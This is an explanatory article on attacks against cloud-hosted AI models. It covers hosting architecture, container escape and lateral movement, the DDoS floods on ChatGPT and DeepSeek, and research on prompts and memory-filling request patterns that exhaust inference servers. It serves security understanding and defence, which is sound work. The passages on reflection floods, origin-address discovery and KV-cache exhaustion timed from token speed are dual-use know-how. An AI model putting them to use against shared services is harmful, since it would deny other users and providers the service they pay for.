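# Attacks on the Cloud Hosting of AI Models: Denial of Service, Supply-Chain Compromise and Lateral Movement

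## How AI models are hosted in the cloud and what can go wrong

Cloud hosting of AI models means running trained models on servers in data centres and answering requests to them over the internet. Engineers call running a trained model *inference*, as distinct from training, the far longer computation that produces the model. Several companies tend to share the work of hosting, so someone who types a question into a chatbot usually cannot tell which machine answers it or which company owns that machine.

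An AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic develops models and sells access to them. An *inference provider* runs models for customers, often models that other companies have released for anyone to use, and sells the answers, usually by the *token* (a word or a piece of a word). A *GPU cloud* rents out servers with AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Specialised GPU clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius are often called *neoclouds*. Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out all kinds of computing, including AI chips. These roles overlap, since Google also develops models and Nebius also sells inference.

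Most of these companies put many customers on the same hardware or software because that is cheaper than giving each customer a separate machine. Each of these customers is a *tenant*, and *tenant isolation* refers to the measures that keep one tenant from reading, altering or slowing another's work.

### The path of one request

When someone sends a question to a chatbot, the request first reaches a *content-delivery network*, servers around the world that receive traffic close to the user, filter out much of the junk and pass the rest to the service's own machines. AI companies tend to buy this service from a specialist. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, which names the outside companies that may handle customers' data, shows Cloudflare in this role as of July 2026. Anthropic's list from the same month, in a copy archived by ConductAtlas (2026), does too.

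The next step is login and billing, where the service establishes who is making the request and how much more the account may use. A person signs in with a password, while a program sends an API key, a long secret string, with every request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service that programs connect to.) Passwords, API keys and access tokens (which are unrelated to tokens of text) are all *credentials*, which prove an identity to a machine and work for anyone who steals them. The AI company or inference provider normally sets the usage limits, while suppliers do much of the checking and charging. OpenAI uses Okta for logins. Anthropic uses WorkOS for single sign-on, which lets employees log in through their employer's account, and Stripe for billing.

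The request then arrives at a *gateway*, which picks a server from a pool of model servers. According to *Lodestar* (Lim, Shan and colleagues, 2026), the gateway splits the prompt into tokens, looks up which servers have already processed the same opening text, and applies a rule that usually also considers how busy each server is. Many requests begin with the same long instructions, and a server that has already processed them can skip that work. In Alibaba's production system, described in *RTP-LLM* (2026), a front end turns the text into tokens, then sends the prompt's length and a set of lookup keys to a coordinator, which chooses the machine. Whoever runs the models usually runs this gateway as well. Engineers also use the word "gateway" for software that many customers run on their own side to reach the models of several AI companies through a single address. This second kind of gateway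 commonly holds the customer's access keys for all of those models.

The request joins a queue on the chosen machine. A *scheduler* selects many waiting requests for the GPU to process together as a batch, because serving one user after another would waste most of the GPU's capacity. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that requests in the same batch compete for the GPU's computing power and memory, so tenants can slow each other down without meaning to.

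The scheduler is part of the *inference server*, the program that loads the model and runs it, such as the widely used vLLM and SGLang. The server handles each prompt in two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, it produces the rest one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. To avoid repeating earlier calculations, the server keeps their intermediate results for each token of the conversation in a memory called the *KV cache* (for "key-value"). The AI company or inference provider runs the inference server, unless the customer has rented bare GPU machines and runs it themselves.

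The GPU does the arithmetic. The model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training, stay in the chip's own memory while the service runs, and a large model needs several chips working together. The company serving the model usually doesn't own this hardware. In the arrangement that *CloakLM* (2026) describes, that company controls the software, while a cloud company owns the servers, the chips and the connections between them. The company serving the model cannot check who else has access to the hardware. OpenAI lists six suppliers of cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cerebras. Anthropic also uses several cloud companies, and its *Where are your servers located?* says that Anthropic may by default route business customers' traffic to selected countries in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia.

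The answer returns along the same route as the question, a few words at a time. The service stores the conversation so that the user can return to it, and nearly every system on the route writes logs, which engineers need to find faults and calculate bills. Outside suppliers also handle some of this data. Snowflake stores data for OpenAI, except for customers who have arranged for OpenAI to retain nothing, and Sentry handles error reports for Anthropic. The KV cache is sometimes stored beyond the chip too. Alibaba's system spreads it across the GPU's memory, the machine's ordinary memory, a remote cache and a storage system.

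Companies that serve models on their own hardware have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a cluster that holds source code, database layouts and prompts from several departments in shared GPU memory and in the machines' logs. An intruder may therefore be able to read conversations from a poorly secured log store without access to the GPU.

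### The machinery underneath

An inference server normally runs as a *container*, a program packaged with the libraries it needs. NIST (2017), the US standards agency, describes containers as operating-system virtualisation combined with software packaging. The virtualisation matters for security because containers on one machine share its *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices.

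A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel, which makes it a stronger boundary than a container. A company that rents a GPU server from a large cloud commonly receives a virtual machine and runs its containers inside it. In a *container escape*, an attacker breaks out of a container and gains control of the machine that runs it. Extra isolation, such as a virtual machine around each workload, can limit the damage. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* guide suggests it where tenants run untrusted code.

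Kubernetes is free software that places containers on machines and restarts them when they fail. The smallest unit it manages is a *pod*, which Kubernetes' *Pods* page defines as one or more containers that share storage and a network address. In AI hosting, a pod might hold a single inference server, and an operator who needs ten copies of the server to keep up with demand runs ten pods.

A *node* is one machine, physical or virtual, on which pods run. Large models run on nodes with GPUs, and a cloud company usually owns the hardware. A *cluster* is a group of nodes that Kubernetes manages as one. If a node fails, Kubernetes starts replacement pods on a healthy node with a free GPU, if there is one.

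Each cluster has a *control plane*, the systems that determine what runs where and who may do what. Cloud companies often run it for their customers, as Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* page notes. Anyone who gains full control of it also controls every model server in the cluster. Unless the operator sets a stricter policy, every pod in the cluster can send traffic to every other pod, and that traffic travels unencrypted.

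A *service account* is an identity for a program. A model server might use one to read a stored password or to fetch its container from a private store. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* page, Kubernetes automatically gives each pod the credentials of its service account unless the operator switches this off. The default account can do almost nothing, and recent versions issue short-lived tokens instead of permanent ones. The danger arises when operators give an account broad rights because narrow ones are tedious to work out.

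One level down, the rented machine as a whole has something similar, called a *cloud metadata service*. This is an internal address where the machine can look up facts about itself and collect temporary credentials for other services in the same cloud. A model server can use these credentials to download weights from storage, so nobody has to write a password into its settings. One set, described in AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, consists of a pair of temporary access keys and a session token. The weakness is that the service gives access to the whole machine rather than to a particular program on it. AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* warns that potentially any software running on the machine can view the metadata, and that customers should keep passwords and long-lived keys out of the part they fill in themselves.

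A *package registry* is an online library from which developers and their machines download ready-made software components. PyPI, the main registry for the Python language, supplies much of what goes into an inference server. Similar registries exist for finished containers and for models. A *build pipeline* is the automated sequence that fetches these components, combines them with the company's own code, tests the result and puts it into service. It needs credentials for the registries and often for the cluster too, so its access is among the most powerful in a hosting company. If an attacker plants code in a package, the pipeline can bring that code into the company's systems. This is one form of *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker reaches a target through software or a supplier that the target trusts.

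### Kinds of harm

Users notice a loss of availability at once, because the service stops responding or responds too slowly to be usable. Equipment failures and faulty updates often cause this. Causing it deliberately is called *denial of service*, or *distributed denial of service* (DDoS) if the traffic comes from many machines. Attackers don't need access to the inside of a system, because they can send traffic to its public address like anyone else.

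Theft can happen while the service keeps working normally. Thieves may target conversations, uploaded documents, credentials and the weights of an unreleased or commercial model, which represent most of what the developer spent on training. *CloakLM* points out that weights change constantly during training, but stay the same in GPU memory while a model in service answers perhaps millions of requests. A thief who can see only fragments may therefore collect them over weeks and reconstruct the full set of weights. Thieves can also take computing time. *LLMjacking* is the theft of access to AI models to use or resell it at the victim's expense, and an unexpected bill may be the first sign of it.

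The remaining harm is tampering with what the service delivers. An intruder might swap the model for an altered one, change the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, or insert code that edits answers before they reach the user. Tampering is probably the hardest of these harms to detect from outside. An outage is obvious and stolen access may show up in a bill, but an altered answer looks like any other, particularly since models make mistakes anyway.

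A single fault can make all of these possible. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) gives the example of an inference server left without a login. A stranger can use up its GPU time, copy or corrupt the model and, with some related tools, run programs on the machine. The same work notes that malicious code in a widely used gateway library sits in the path of every request. From there it could read, change or drop requests.

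### How an intruder spreads

An attacker's first foothold is rarely very useful by itself. Attackers turn a small break-in into a large one through *privilege escalation*, which means turning limited access into greater rights on the same system, and *lateral movement*, which means using access to one system to reach others. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, lists the two separately.

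In a hypothetical example, a small company hosts a translation model on a rented Kubernetes cluster. One node of the cluster also runs a tool for resizing customers' logos, which nobody has updated for two years. An intruder exploits a flaw in the tool to get into its container, which holds little besides logos. The node's kernel is also out of date, and a second flaw there lets the intruder escape from the container and become administrator of the node. This is privilege escalation, because the intruder has gained far greater rights on the same machine. Another pod on the node belongs to the build pipeline, and its service account can write to the storage where the company keeps the translation model. The intruder takes that account's credentials and signs in to the storage, which is lateral movement. The intruder can then copy, replace or delete the model's weights.

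Several boundaries failed in that story, and any of them might have held. Updating the tool would have kept the intruder out, and running it in a virtual machine would have made the escape much harder. If the pipeline had run on its own nodes, the intruder would have found no useful credentials. But the Kubernetes guide cautions that even with separate nodes, a skilled attacker could use the permissions of the node's management program to reach tenants on other nodes.

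Lateral movement does not always require privilege escalation first. If a stolen credential already carries broad rights, the intruder can log in with it, and MITRE notes that using legitimate credentials may be stealthier than bringing in special tools. An AI company also has targets that an ordinary web business lacks. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* entry for AI systems mentions stores of finished models, records of experiments, the notebooks where researchers run code, and training pipelines. It also includes AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, because they commonly hold more permissions than a standard user account.

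### What sets AI hosting apart from web hosting

Much of the above would also apply to an online shop, which can run in containers and miss updates too. But AI hosting differs in some ways, most obviously in the price and scarcity of its chips. OpenAI had to stagger the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 because it had "run out of GPUs", according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. A web host can keep spare servers at modest cost, but idle GPUs are very expensive. New model servers also take time to start. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay at tens of seconds to minutes for services that launch servers on demand, since many gigabytes of weights have to reach the chip first.

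Scarcity also pushes providers to share GPUs between customers. Lee and colleagues surveyed providers' offerings and found that Together AI and Nebius sell single-tenant GPUs, while Microsoft's Azure and Google sell reserved capacity with guaranteed throughput. On the standard tiers of Google and AWS, speed varies with load. On even cheaper tiers, the provider may slow or postpone a customer's requests. Customers who choose a tier by price may not realise that they are also choosing how exposed they are to problems caused by other tenants.

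Requests to a model also vary widely in processing time. Lim and colleagues note that an ordinary web request may take tens of milliseconds on a common processor, while a single request to a language model can occupy an expensive GPU for a few seconds to tens of seconds, depending largely on the length of the prompt and answer. A limit on requests per minute therefore doesn't reliably cap the load on a model server, though it protects a website fairly well.

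Customers' uploads are also a risk, because some model and dataset file formats can contain code that runs when a server opens the file. Web hosts have run strangers' programs for decades and know to treat them as programs, but a model or a dataset looks like inert data.

The chain of suppliers is long and in places circular. OpenAI lists 19 outside companies that may handle customers' data, from chip operators to customer-support firms. Some of these companies have AI suppliers of their own. In October 2025, Cloudflare listed CoreWeave, Nebius, OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers for its AI services, and OpenAI and Anthropic are also its customers. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, and *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) reports that since June 2026 OpenAI's infrastructure can handle some requests to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A business that pays a second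 AI company as a backup may therefore depend on the same content-delivery network and some of the same data centres for both. Outsiders can't easily judge how much damage a failure at one supplier would do, because these lists don't show how much of the traffic each supplier carries. They also leave out the open-source packages that run on the servers, whose developers often have no contract with anyone.

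## Traffic floods against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

A traffic flood is a denial-of-service attack that sends a service more traffic than its network or servers can handle. Such floods coincided with long disruptions of ChatGPT in November 2023 and of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in January 2025. Both services also had unusually many real users at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the disruption the attackers caused.

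### How a flood works

A network-level flood targets the connection to the service. The attacker sends so many packets (the small units in which data crosses the internet) that they fill the line into the data centre or overwhelm the equipment that sorts them, and users' packets never arrive. The contents of the attacker's packets hardly matter. In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) estimates that 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm a server or website, and that a thousand times as much can knock most unprotected data centres offline.

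Few attackers own that much capacity, so they use other people's. Many rent a *botnet*, a collection of hijacked devices such as home routers and video recorders. Another method is the *reflection attack*, in which the attacker sends a short query to a public server with the victim's address forged as the sender's, so the server replies to the victim. This works with protocols that send data without first setting up a connection, because nothing in the exchange exposes the forgery. The reply can also be much larger than the query. For CLDAP, a protocol for looking things up in an organisation's directory, Cloudflare estimates that it is tens to hundreds of times the size. Attackers abuse several other protocols this way, including NTP, which sets computers' clocks, SSDP, which helps devices on a home network find each other, and memcached, which websites use to store data for quick access.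 The victim receives the flood from many ordinary servers and nothing directly from the attacker's machine.

In a flood at web-request level, the attacker's machines complete a normal connection and then request a page, try to log in or send a prompt. They can't forge their addresses, because they must receive replies to set up the connection. Attackers therefore send the requests through botnets or *proxies*, machines that pass on traffic for others. Each request makes the service do some work, such as checking an account or running the model, so far less traffic can do damage. The traffic also resembles that of real users, which makes it harder to filter out.

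### ChatGPT, November 2023

OpenAI's problems began on 7 November 2023, while it was unveiling new products. The next morning ChatGPT went down completely for about 90 minutes, according to *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*. Altman at first blamed interest in the new products "far outpacing our expectations", The Stack reported. The Decoder's *DDoS attack hits ChatGPT and OpenAI's API* (2023) adds that OpenAI was staggering the launch and that Altman expected more instability.

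The outages resumed that afternoon. OpenAI's incident report, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), begins at 12:03 Pacific time on 8 November. Engineers announced a fix 38 minutes later, but the fix did not last. At 19:49 the company attributed the outages to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". It closed the incident at 13:21 the next day, a little over 25 hours after the report began. OpenAI described the outages as periodic, so ChatGPT was not down for all of that time.

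A group called Anonymous Sudan used the messaging service Telegram to claim responsibility for the attack. The group said it chose OpenAI partly because the company was American and partly because of its alleged cooperation with Israel, according to SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack*. SecurityWeek, like much of the security industry at the time, thought the group had no real ties to Sudan and was probably linked to Russian hackers.

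US prosecutors came to a different view and in October 2024 unsealed charges against two Sudanese brothers, Ahmed and Alaa Omer, who according to KrebsOnSecurity (2024) also rented out their attack tools for as little as $150 a day. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleges that Ahmed Omer or an accomplice attacked OpenAI from 7 to 8 November through the group's own server, which relayed its traffic through many proxies. It also alleges an attack in January 2024 on the API of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The Record reported that Ahmed Omer could face life in prison and Alaa Omer up to five years, and that both men had reportedly been in custody since March 2024.

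Anonymous Sudan's claims of responsibility are weak evidence. The group often supported them with reports from Check Host, a public service that tests whether a website responds. These reports can confirm that a site is down, but anyone who notices an outage can produce one and claim to have caused it. The group's server activity is much better evidence, if prosecutors can prove it. OpenAI, which could see its own traffic, also described an attack on one of the two days that the grand jury names. An attack therefore seems very likely, though the new products probably left OpenAI with less capacity to absorb it.

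### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app was the top free app in Apple's App Store. On 27 January, US time, the company said its services were under "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations, according to TechTarget's *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service*. Existing users could still log in, but for a time only people with a Chinese mobile number could reliably sign up.

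DeepSeek did not describe the attacks. The most detailed account comes from NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025). NSFOCUS sells protection against such floods, as TechTarget (2025) points out, so it has a commercial interest in making them look serious. It detected these waves:

| Target | Start (Beijing time) | Average duration | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat address | 20 January, 23:21; 25 January, 11:18 | Over an hour | NTP and SSDP reflection |
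| API address | 25 January, 15:33; 26 January, 13:12; 27 January, 18:09 | 35 minutes | NTP and memcached reflection |
| Main site, API and chat | 28 January, 13:12 and 15:01 | Over 30 minutes | NTP and CLDAP reflection, among others |

Between the attacks of 27 and 28 January, DeepSeek moved its service to a different network address, and the attackers followed. NSFOCUS took this as a sign of "high tactical literacy" and of a professional team, which seems too strong. The name api.deepseek.com has to point to the current address for customers to reach the service, so attackers can look up the address just as easily. The attackers also weren't especially quick, since the new wave came 13 hours after DeepSeek had announced the attacks.

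NSFOCUS also traced the attack infrastructure, most often to the United States (20%), the United Kingdom (17%) and Australia (9%). In a reflection attack, the packets come from servers that the attacker has tricked into replying, so these shares may indicate where badly configured servers are located more than where the attackers live.

XLab, another security company, described a longer campaign in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025), published by the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. XLab saw suspicious requests through proxies from early January, then reflection attacks from 20 January. On 27 and 28 January the attackers turned mainly to web requests that imitated ordinary users. There was also a burst of password guessing from US addresses on 28 January. Half of those addresses belonged to virtual private networks,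 services that hide a user's location, which XLab thought might be related to DeepSeek's restrictions on foreign users. Some of the apparent attackers may therefore have been people trying to use DeepSeek.

According to XLab in Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025), two botnets for hire, HailBot and RapperBot, joined the attacks on DeepSeek on 30 January. XLab's *Botnets Never Die* (2025) also names DeepSeek as a RapperBot target, but dates the attack to February.

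US agents shut RapperBot down in August 2025 and arrested Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon. A year later, Foltz signed an agreement to plead guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026). The targets that prosecutors have described publicly are a US government network, a social media platform and many US technology companies, so the claim that RapperBot attacked DeepSeek depends on XLab's report. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that Foltz admitted to wiping the botnet's logs of users and attacks about once a week, so nobody may ever learn who paid for the attack on DeepSeek.

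### Telling an attack from a rush of users

Researchers at the security company Trend Micro told TechTarget in January 2025 that DeepSeek's trouble could have come from a targeted attack or from its sudden popularity, and that the cause was difficult to confirm without more detail. Later findings from NSFOCUS and XLab are strong evidence that someone attacked DeepSeek, but they don't show whether the attacks caused most of the disruption.

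The timing gives some reason for doubt. The three waves that NSFOCUS detected against the API between 25 and 27 January lasted less than two hours in total, yet the API was still not fully working on the evening of 28 January. A journalist who tried the API platform the next morning found a maintenance notice. NSFOCUS may have missed other waves, and Cloudflare warns that services can take hours or days to recover from even a short flood. But a shortage of GPUs for new users would have looked much the same from outside.

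The limit on registrations also fits both explanations. It keeps newcomers from adding to the load and can hinder attackers who need accounts, but it does not stop reflected packets, which never reach a login page. XLab thought the web-request floods were affecting registration itself, which would be another reason to restrict it. The attacks and the new users probably made each other's effects worse.

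DeepSeek's outage of 29 to 30 March 2026 looked much like the result of an attack, though nobody reported one. Caixin's *DeepSeek Goes Out for 10 Hours Amid China’s AI Demand Surge* (2026) says it lasted more than 10 hours. An AI-generated timeline on the same page runs from 21:35, when DeepSeek began investigating, to 10:33 the next morning, or about 13 hours. Different starting points and a brief recovery just after midnight may explain some of the difference. Developers guessed that the cause was a system update before a new model, changes to the service's infrastructure, or too many users. Other Chinese AI companies were struggling with demand that month, and MiniMax had announced that it would slow its service at peak hours. International Business Times' *DeepSeek Down?* (2026) covered another partial DeepSeek outage in October 2026.

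Carrier Management (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed "unprecedented demand" when Claude's website and apps went down in early March 2026, and that businesses that had built Claude into their own systems noticed nothing. This suggests that the models were running and the fault was in the systems through which website and app users reach them, but a flood of traffic aimed only at the website could have had the same effect.

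The operator's own traffic records would usually show whether a spike came from an attack or from real users. Reflection attacks are easy to identify, because real users would not cause masses of NTP replies to requests the service never sent. Floods of web requests are harder to distinguish from real demand. Traffic from real users tends to follow the time of day or the news, and most of them go on to hold a conversation. Bots may start and stop together, repeat the same request or come from addresses that have attacked others before. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) found that nearly 70% of the web-request floods on Cloudflare's customers came from botnets the company already knew, and that about another 20% involved fake browsers or suspicious details in the requests.

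Outsiders can sometimes find direct evidence too. Researchers who monitor a botnet's control servers can see the order to attack a particular address, and police who seize such a server may find its logs. Without such evidence, a company's statement that it is under attack is hard to check, and the company can be mistaken. According to The Stack, OpenAI's engineers thought they were facing an attack when ChatGPT first launched, but the traffic came from real users. IDM's *DDoS attack surge threatens critical infrastructure* reports that Cloudflare suspected a botnet at the start of its worldwide outage of 18 November 2025, before finding that the fault was its own.

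No AI provider appears to have publicly confirmed that a flood took its service down in 2026. Attackers may still be trying, with providers' defences stopping most of what reaches them. Yoachimik and Pacheco saw web-request attack traffic against a sample of leading generative AI companies rise by as much as 347% in a single month, September 2025, but they gave no starting figure, so the traffic may still have been too low to be dangerous. In its report on the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million network-level attacks on all kinds of customers, about three times as many as a year earlier. Most were small, and the number above one terabit per second (a million megabits) fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third, possibly because police had dismantled four large botnets earlier in the year.

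### The standard defences and where they stop

The main defence is to filter traffic at the edge of the network, before it reaches the model servers. A content-delivery network spreads the flood over its many sites, so no single line carries all of it, and discards types of packet the service never uses. It can also block a botnet for all its customers once the botnet has attacked one of them. The filtering has to be automatic because most attacks are short. In the third quarter of 2026, 96% of the network-level attacks that Cloudflare stopped ended in under ten minutes, too soon for a person to read the alert and respond.

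Automatic filters sometimes block legitimate traffic. On 23 July 2026, a maintenance error at one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers cut off traffic to and from one region. According to OpenAI (2026), service had begun to recover when the supplier's automatic flood protection dropped traffic in more regions, disrupting service again. OpenAI's engineers had to get the supplier to lift the protection from critical systems. The incident lasted nearly seven hours and involved no attacker.

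The filtering company can also fail. Solano (2025) notes that ChatGPT went down when a configuration error brought down Cloudflare in November 2025. An AI company can keep a second route to its servers for such outages, but that route needs its own filtering, or attackers will use it.

Spare capacity, which large networks have plenty of, helps absorb floods that get past the filters. Cloudflare says its network has 500 terabits per second of capacity, and the largest attack that Yoachimik and Pacheco describe, a record at the time, reached 29.7. That much capacity would be too expensive for a single company. In the complaint against Foltz, a federal investigator estimated that 30 seconds of RapperBot's traffic could cost a victim between $500 and $10,000, and warned that buying enough capacity to withstand such attacks could also be "prohibitively expensive". Extra bandwidth also doesn't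 reduce the load on GPUs, which are even scarcer.

Edge filtering only works if traffic has to pass through the edge. An attacker who learns the *origin address*, the address of the servers behind the filter, can flood them directly. The Omer indictment describes an attempt in May 2023, when Ahmed Omer offered money for the hidden address of an Israeli government website, attacked an address someone supplied, and complained that the site stayed up. A company that moves behind a filter should change its origin address, because old records may still list the previous one, and set its servers to accept connections only from the filter.

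To stop a flood of web requests, a provider has to check the sender more closely. One way is a *challenge*, a small test that a real browser passes, often without the user noticing, and a simple bot fails. More capable bots run real browsers and pass. Cloudflare's version, Turnstile, stopped working in the outage of November 2025, so it can also become a single point of failure. Challenges are little use for an API, because its legitimate customers are programs. There the provider has to rely on API keys and limits on each account, and an attacker who has a valid key and sends only a few requests that each need a lot of computation may not stand out.

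## Requests that exhaust a model server

Anyone with an ordinary account can try to slow a model server by sending a few requests that each take a lot of computation. Researchers have demonstrated several versions of this attack since 2020, nearly always on their own servers, and their results differ widely on how much the attack affects other users.

### Why one request can hold up others

Prefill, in which an inference server processes the prompt, is mostly arithmetic. The part that compares the prompt's tokens with each other grows with the square of the prompt's length. Decoding, in which the server generates the answer after its first token, needs less arithmetic per token, but for each token the chip must read the model's weights and the conversation's whole KV cache from memory. According to *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the computing resources an answer uses grow roughly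 in line with its length. The user sets the prompt's length, but the answer's length depends on the model, and the server can't determine it in advance.

On a server that handles one request at a time, a request for a one-word answer has to wait for a long essay ahead of it to finish. Engineers call this *head-of-line blocking*. As *Clairvoyant* (2026) explains, vLLM and similar servers mostly avoid it through *continuous batching*. After each step, in which every running request gains a token, the server removes finished requests and admits waiting ones. A short request can then start and finish while a long one is still running. But the server has to hold a separate KV cache for every running request, so memory often runs out before computing power does.

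### How much memory a conversation takes

For every token, each layer of the model stores a "key" and a "value", two sets of numbers that the model needs when it processes later tokens. The layer divides each set among several *key-value heads*, and the *head dimension* is how many numbers one head stores. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, use this formula for the size of the cache:

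bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

An open model with about 70 billion weights typically has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and stores each number in 2 bytes. Its keys and values take up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A conversation of 131,072 tokens, a common maximum, takes up about 43 GB. A server with 500 GB free after loading the weights can hold about 11 such conversations, or about 760 conversations of 2,000 tokens.

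This estimate is rough. It assumes each conversation uses its full share of memory from the start, although the cache grows as the answer does. Conversations with the same opening can share part of their cache, some models compress it, and some servers halve the total by storing each value in one byte. The server also needs working memory for its calculations, and operators usually cap the number of running requests, perhaps well below 760. Even so, a dozen users with very long conversations can take up as much memory as several hundred with ordinary ones.

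### What the scheduler does when memory runs out

Wang and colleagues explain that vLLM, by default, keeps one queue of waiting requests and one of running requests, and admits waiting requests in order of arrival. If the first waiting request needs more memory than is free, the server doesn't check whether a smaller request further back would fit. All the requests behind the first one have to wait, even if the GPU has computing power to spare.

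Running requests need more memory with every token, so the server can also run out in the middle of an answer. It then evicts the request it admitted most recently, a step called *preemption*, and puts it back at the front of the waiting queue. Recent versions of vLLM throw away the evicted request's cache, so when the request resumes, the server has to process the prompt and the partial answer again. Older versions copied the cache to the machine's ordinary memory and back, which is also slow.

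Preemption can help an attacker. When memory is nearly full, a few extra tokens are enough to make the server preempt another user's request, and it may then have to recompute thousands of tokens of that conversation.

### Attacks that provoke long answers

The first research of this kind, in 2020, described *sponge examples*, inputs that make a model use as much time or energy as possible. The researchers tested Microsoft's Azure translator, a commercial service, by repeatedly altering short texts and keeping those that took longest to translate. The translation time for a 50-character input rose from about a millisecond to as much as six seconds. They sent one text at a time, so the test did not show whether other customers would have noticed a slowdown.

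Later work focused on chatbots, which stop writing when they produce a special end marker. In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for short strings of text that make this marker unlikely. The search requires full access to the model's weights, so it works directly only on open models. On 13 of them, answers became roughly 2 to 13 times longer and usually ran to the permitted maximum. The effect weakened when the model chose its words more randomly. At a high randomness setting, the average total length for StableLM fell by half.

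Dong and colleagues also rented a model server from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and attacked it while simulating other users. One attacker among ten users, or five among a hundred, was enough to significantly increase waiting times. The other users' requests took no longer than usual to process but spent far longer in the queue.

*ThinkTrap* works without access to the weights. Li and colleagues sent prompts to a model, measured the length of its answers and used the results to improve the next attempt. On four of the eight models tested, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they needed at most 10,000 tokens to find a prompt that produced an answer of 4,096 tokens or more. The search cost about two cents for DeepSeek's R1 and ten cents for Gemini. Prompts found on one model often worked on others trained on the same examples, but mostly failed on unrelated ones.

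Li and colleagues measured only the length of answers on commercial services, and they informed the companies in October 2025. They used their own machines to measure the damage to other users. On four old consumer graphics cards, ten hostile prompts a minute filled the memory after about 80, and many requests then failed. On a larger private server with 16 Huawei AI chips, five hostile prompts a minute made responses up to 100 times slower.

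The threshold of 4,096 tokens is low for a *reasoning model*, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) found that three such models used an average of 8,923 reasoning tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 21,080 on Sudoku puzzles. Honest users' requests can therefore take as much computation as many hostile ones.

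Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a model to write short, natural-sounding questions that make reasoning models work for a very long time. Training required access to the internals of an open model, but the questions also worked on other models. Across ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the reasoning and answers averaged 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as for ordinary questions. They then simulated a server on which 10% of requests were hostile and responses were capped at about 32,000 tokens. The hostile requests took 64.3% of the computing time, about 16 times as much per request as the honest ones, and honest users' throughput roughly halved. These effects on the server were measured only in simulation, and the tests on commercial services showed only that their models would produce the long responses.

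### Why long answers are often not enough

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these attacks mainly slow the attacker's own requests. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on vLLM and made half to three-quarters of the requests hostile. Other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and later tokens arrived about 7% more slowly.

If a model server can run B requests at once and has enough memory, a hostile request takes one of the B places, however long it runs. The average extra wait for the first token of another user's response is then at most the time needed to process the hostile prompt, divided by B. With 16 places and a prompt that takes a tenth of a second to process, this limit is about 6 milliseconds. The limit no longer holds once the server is overloaded or its memory is full.

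Differences in the servers probably explain much of the gap between these results and those of Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues ran their four-card test on old hardware, using a general-purpose software library and no dedicated inference server. Dong and colleagues also tested small deployments, where a few long requests can take up most of the places.

Wang and colleagues therefore designed an attack on memory. It first fills the cache with long requests, so that new requests have to queue, and then adds small ones to keep the server evicting and redoing work. An outside attacker can't see how full the memory is, but can estimate it from how fast tokens arrive, because the chip reads every running conversation's cache at each step. The attacker needs an ordinary account, and a rented copy of the same model on the same type of GPU to learn how token speed corresponds to memory use.

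The table shows the average wait for the first token on vLLM with a single GPU. The middle column uses prompts from Dong and colleagues' method, and the last column uses the memory attack with plainly worded requests.

| Model | No attack | Long answers only | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.12 s | 11.05 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 0.13 s | 97.83 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 0.10 s | 5.31 s |

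Each run of the memory attack cost less than a dollar at the token prices that Wang and colleagues assumed, and about 40% less when honest users were already filling much of the memory. An attack of the same strength failed on a server that spread the model over eight GPUs, so a large provider with thousands of GPUs should be much harder to exhaust than a company with one or two servers.

Wang and colleagues worked with an industry partner to test whether token timing reveals memory use in production, but they did not attack any commercial service. Their estimator chose the right range of memory use 87% of the time in the laboratory, 77% on one production server, and 68% when a gateway alternated between two servers. An outsider can apparently observe the load on a real service, but it is unknown whether the full attack would work there.

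### Trouble in gateways and shared caches

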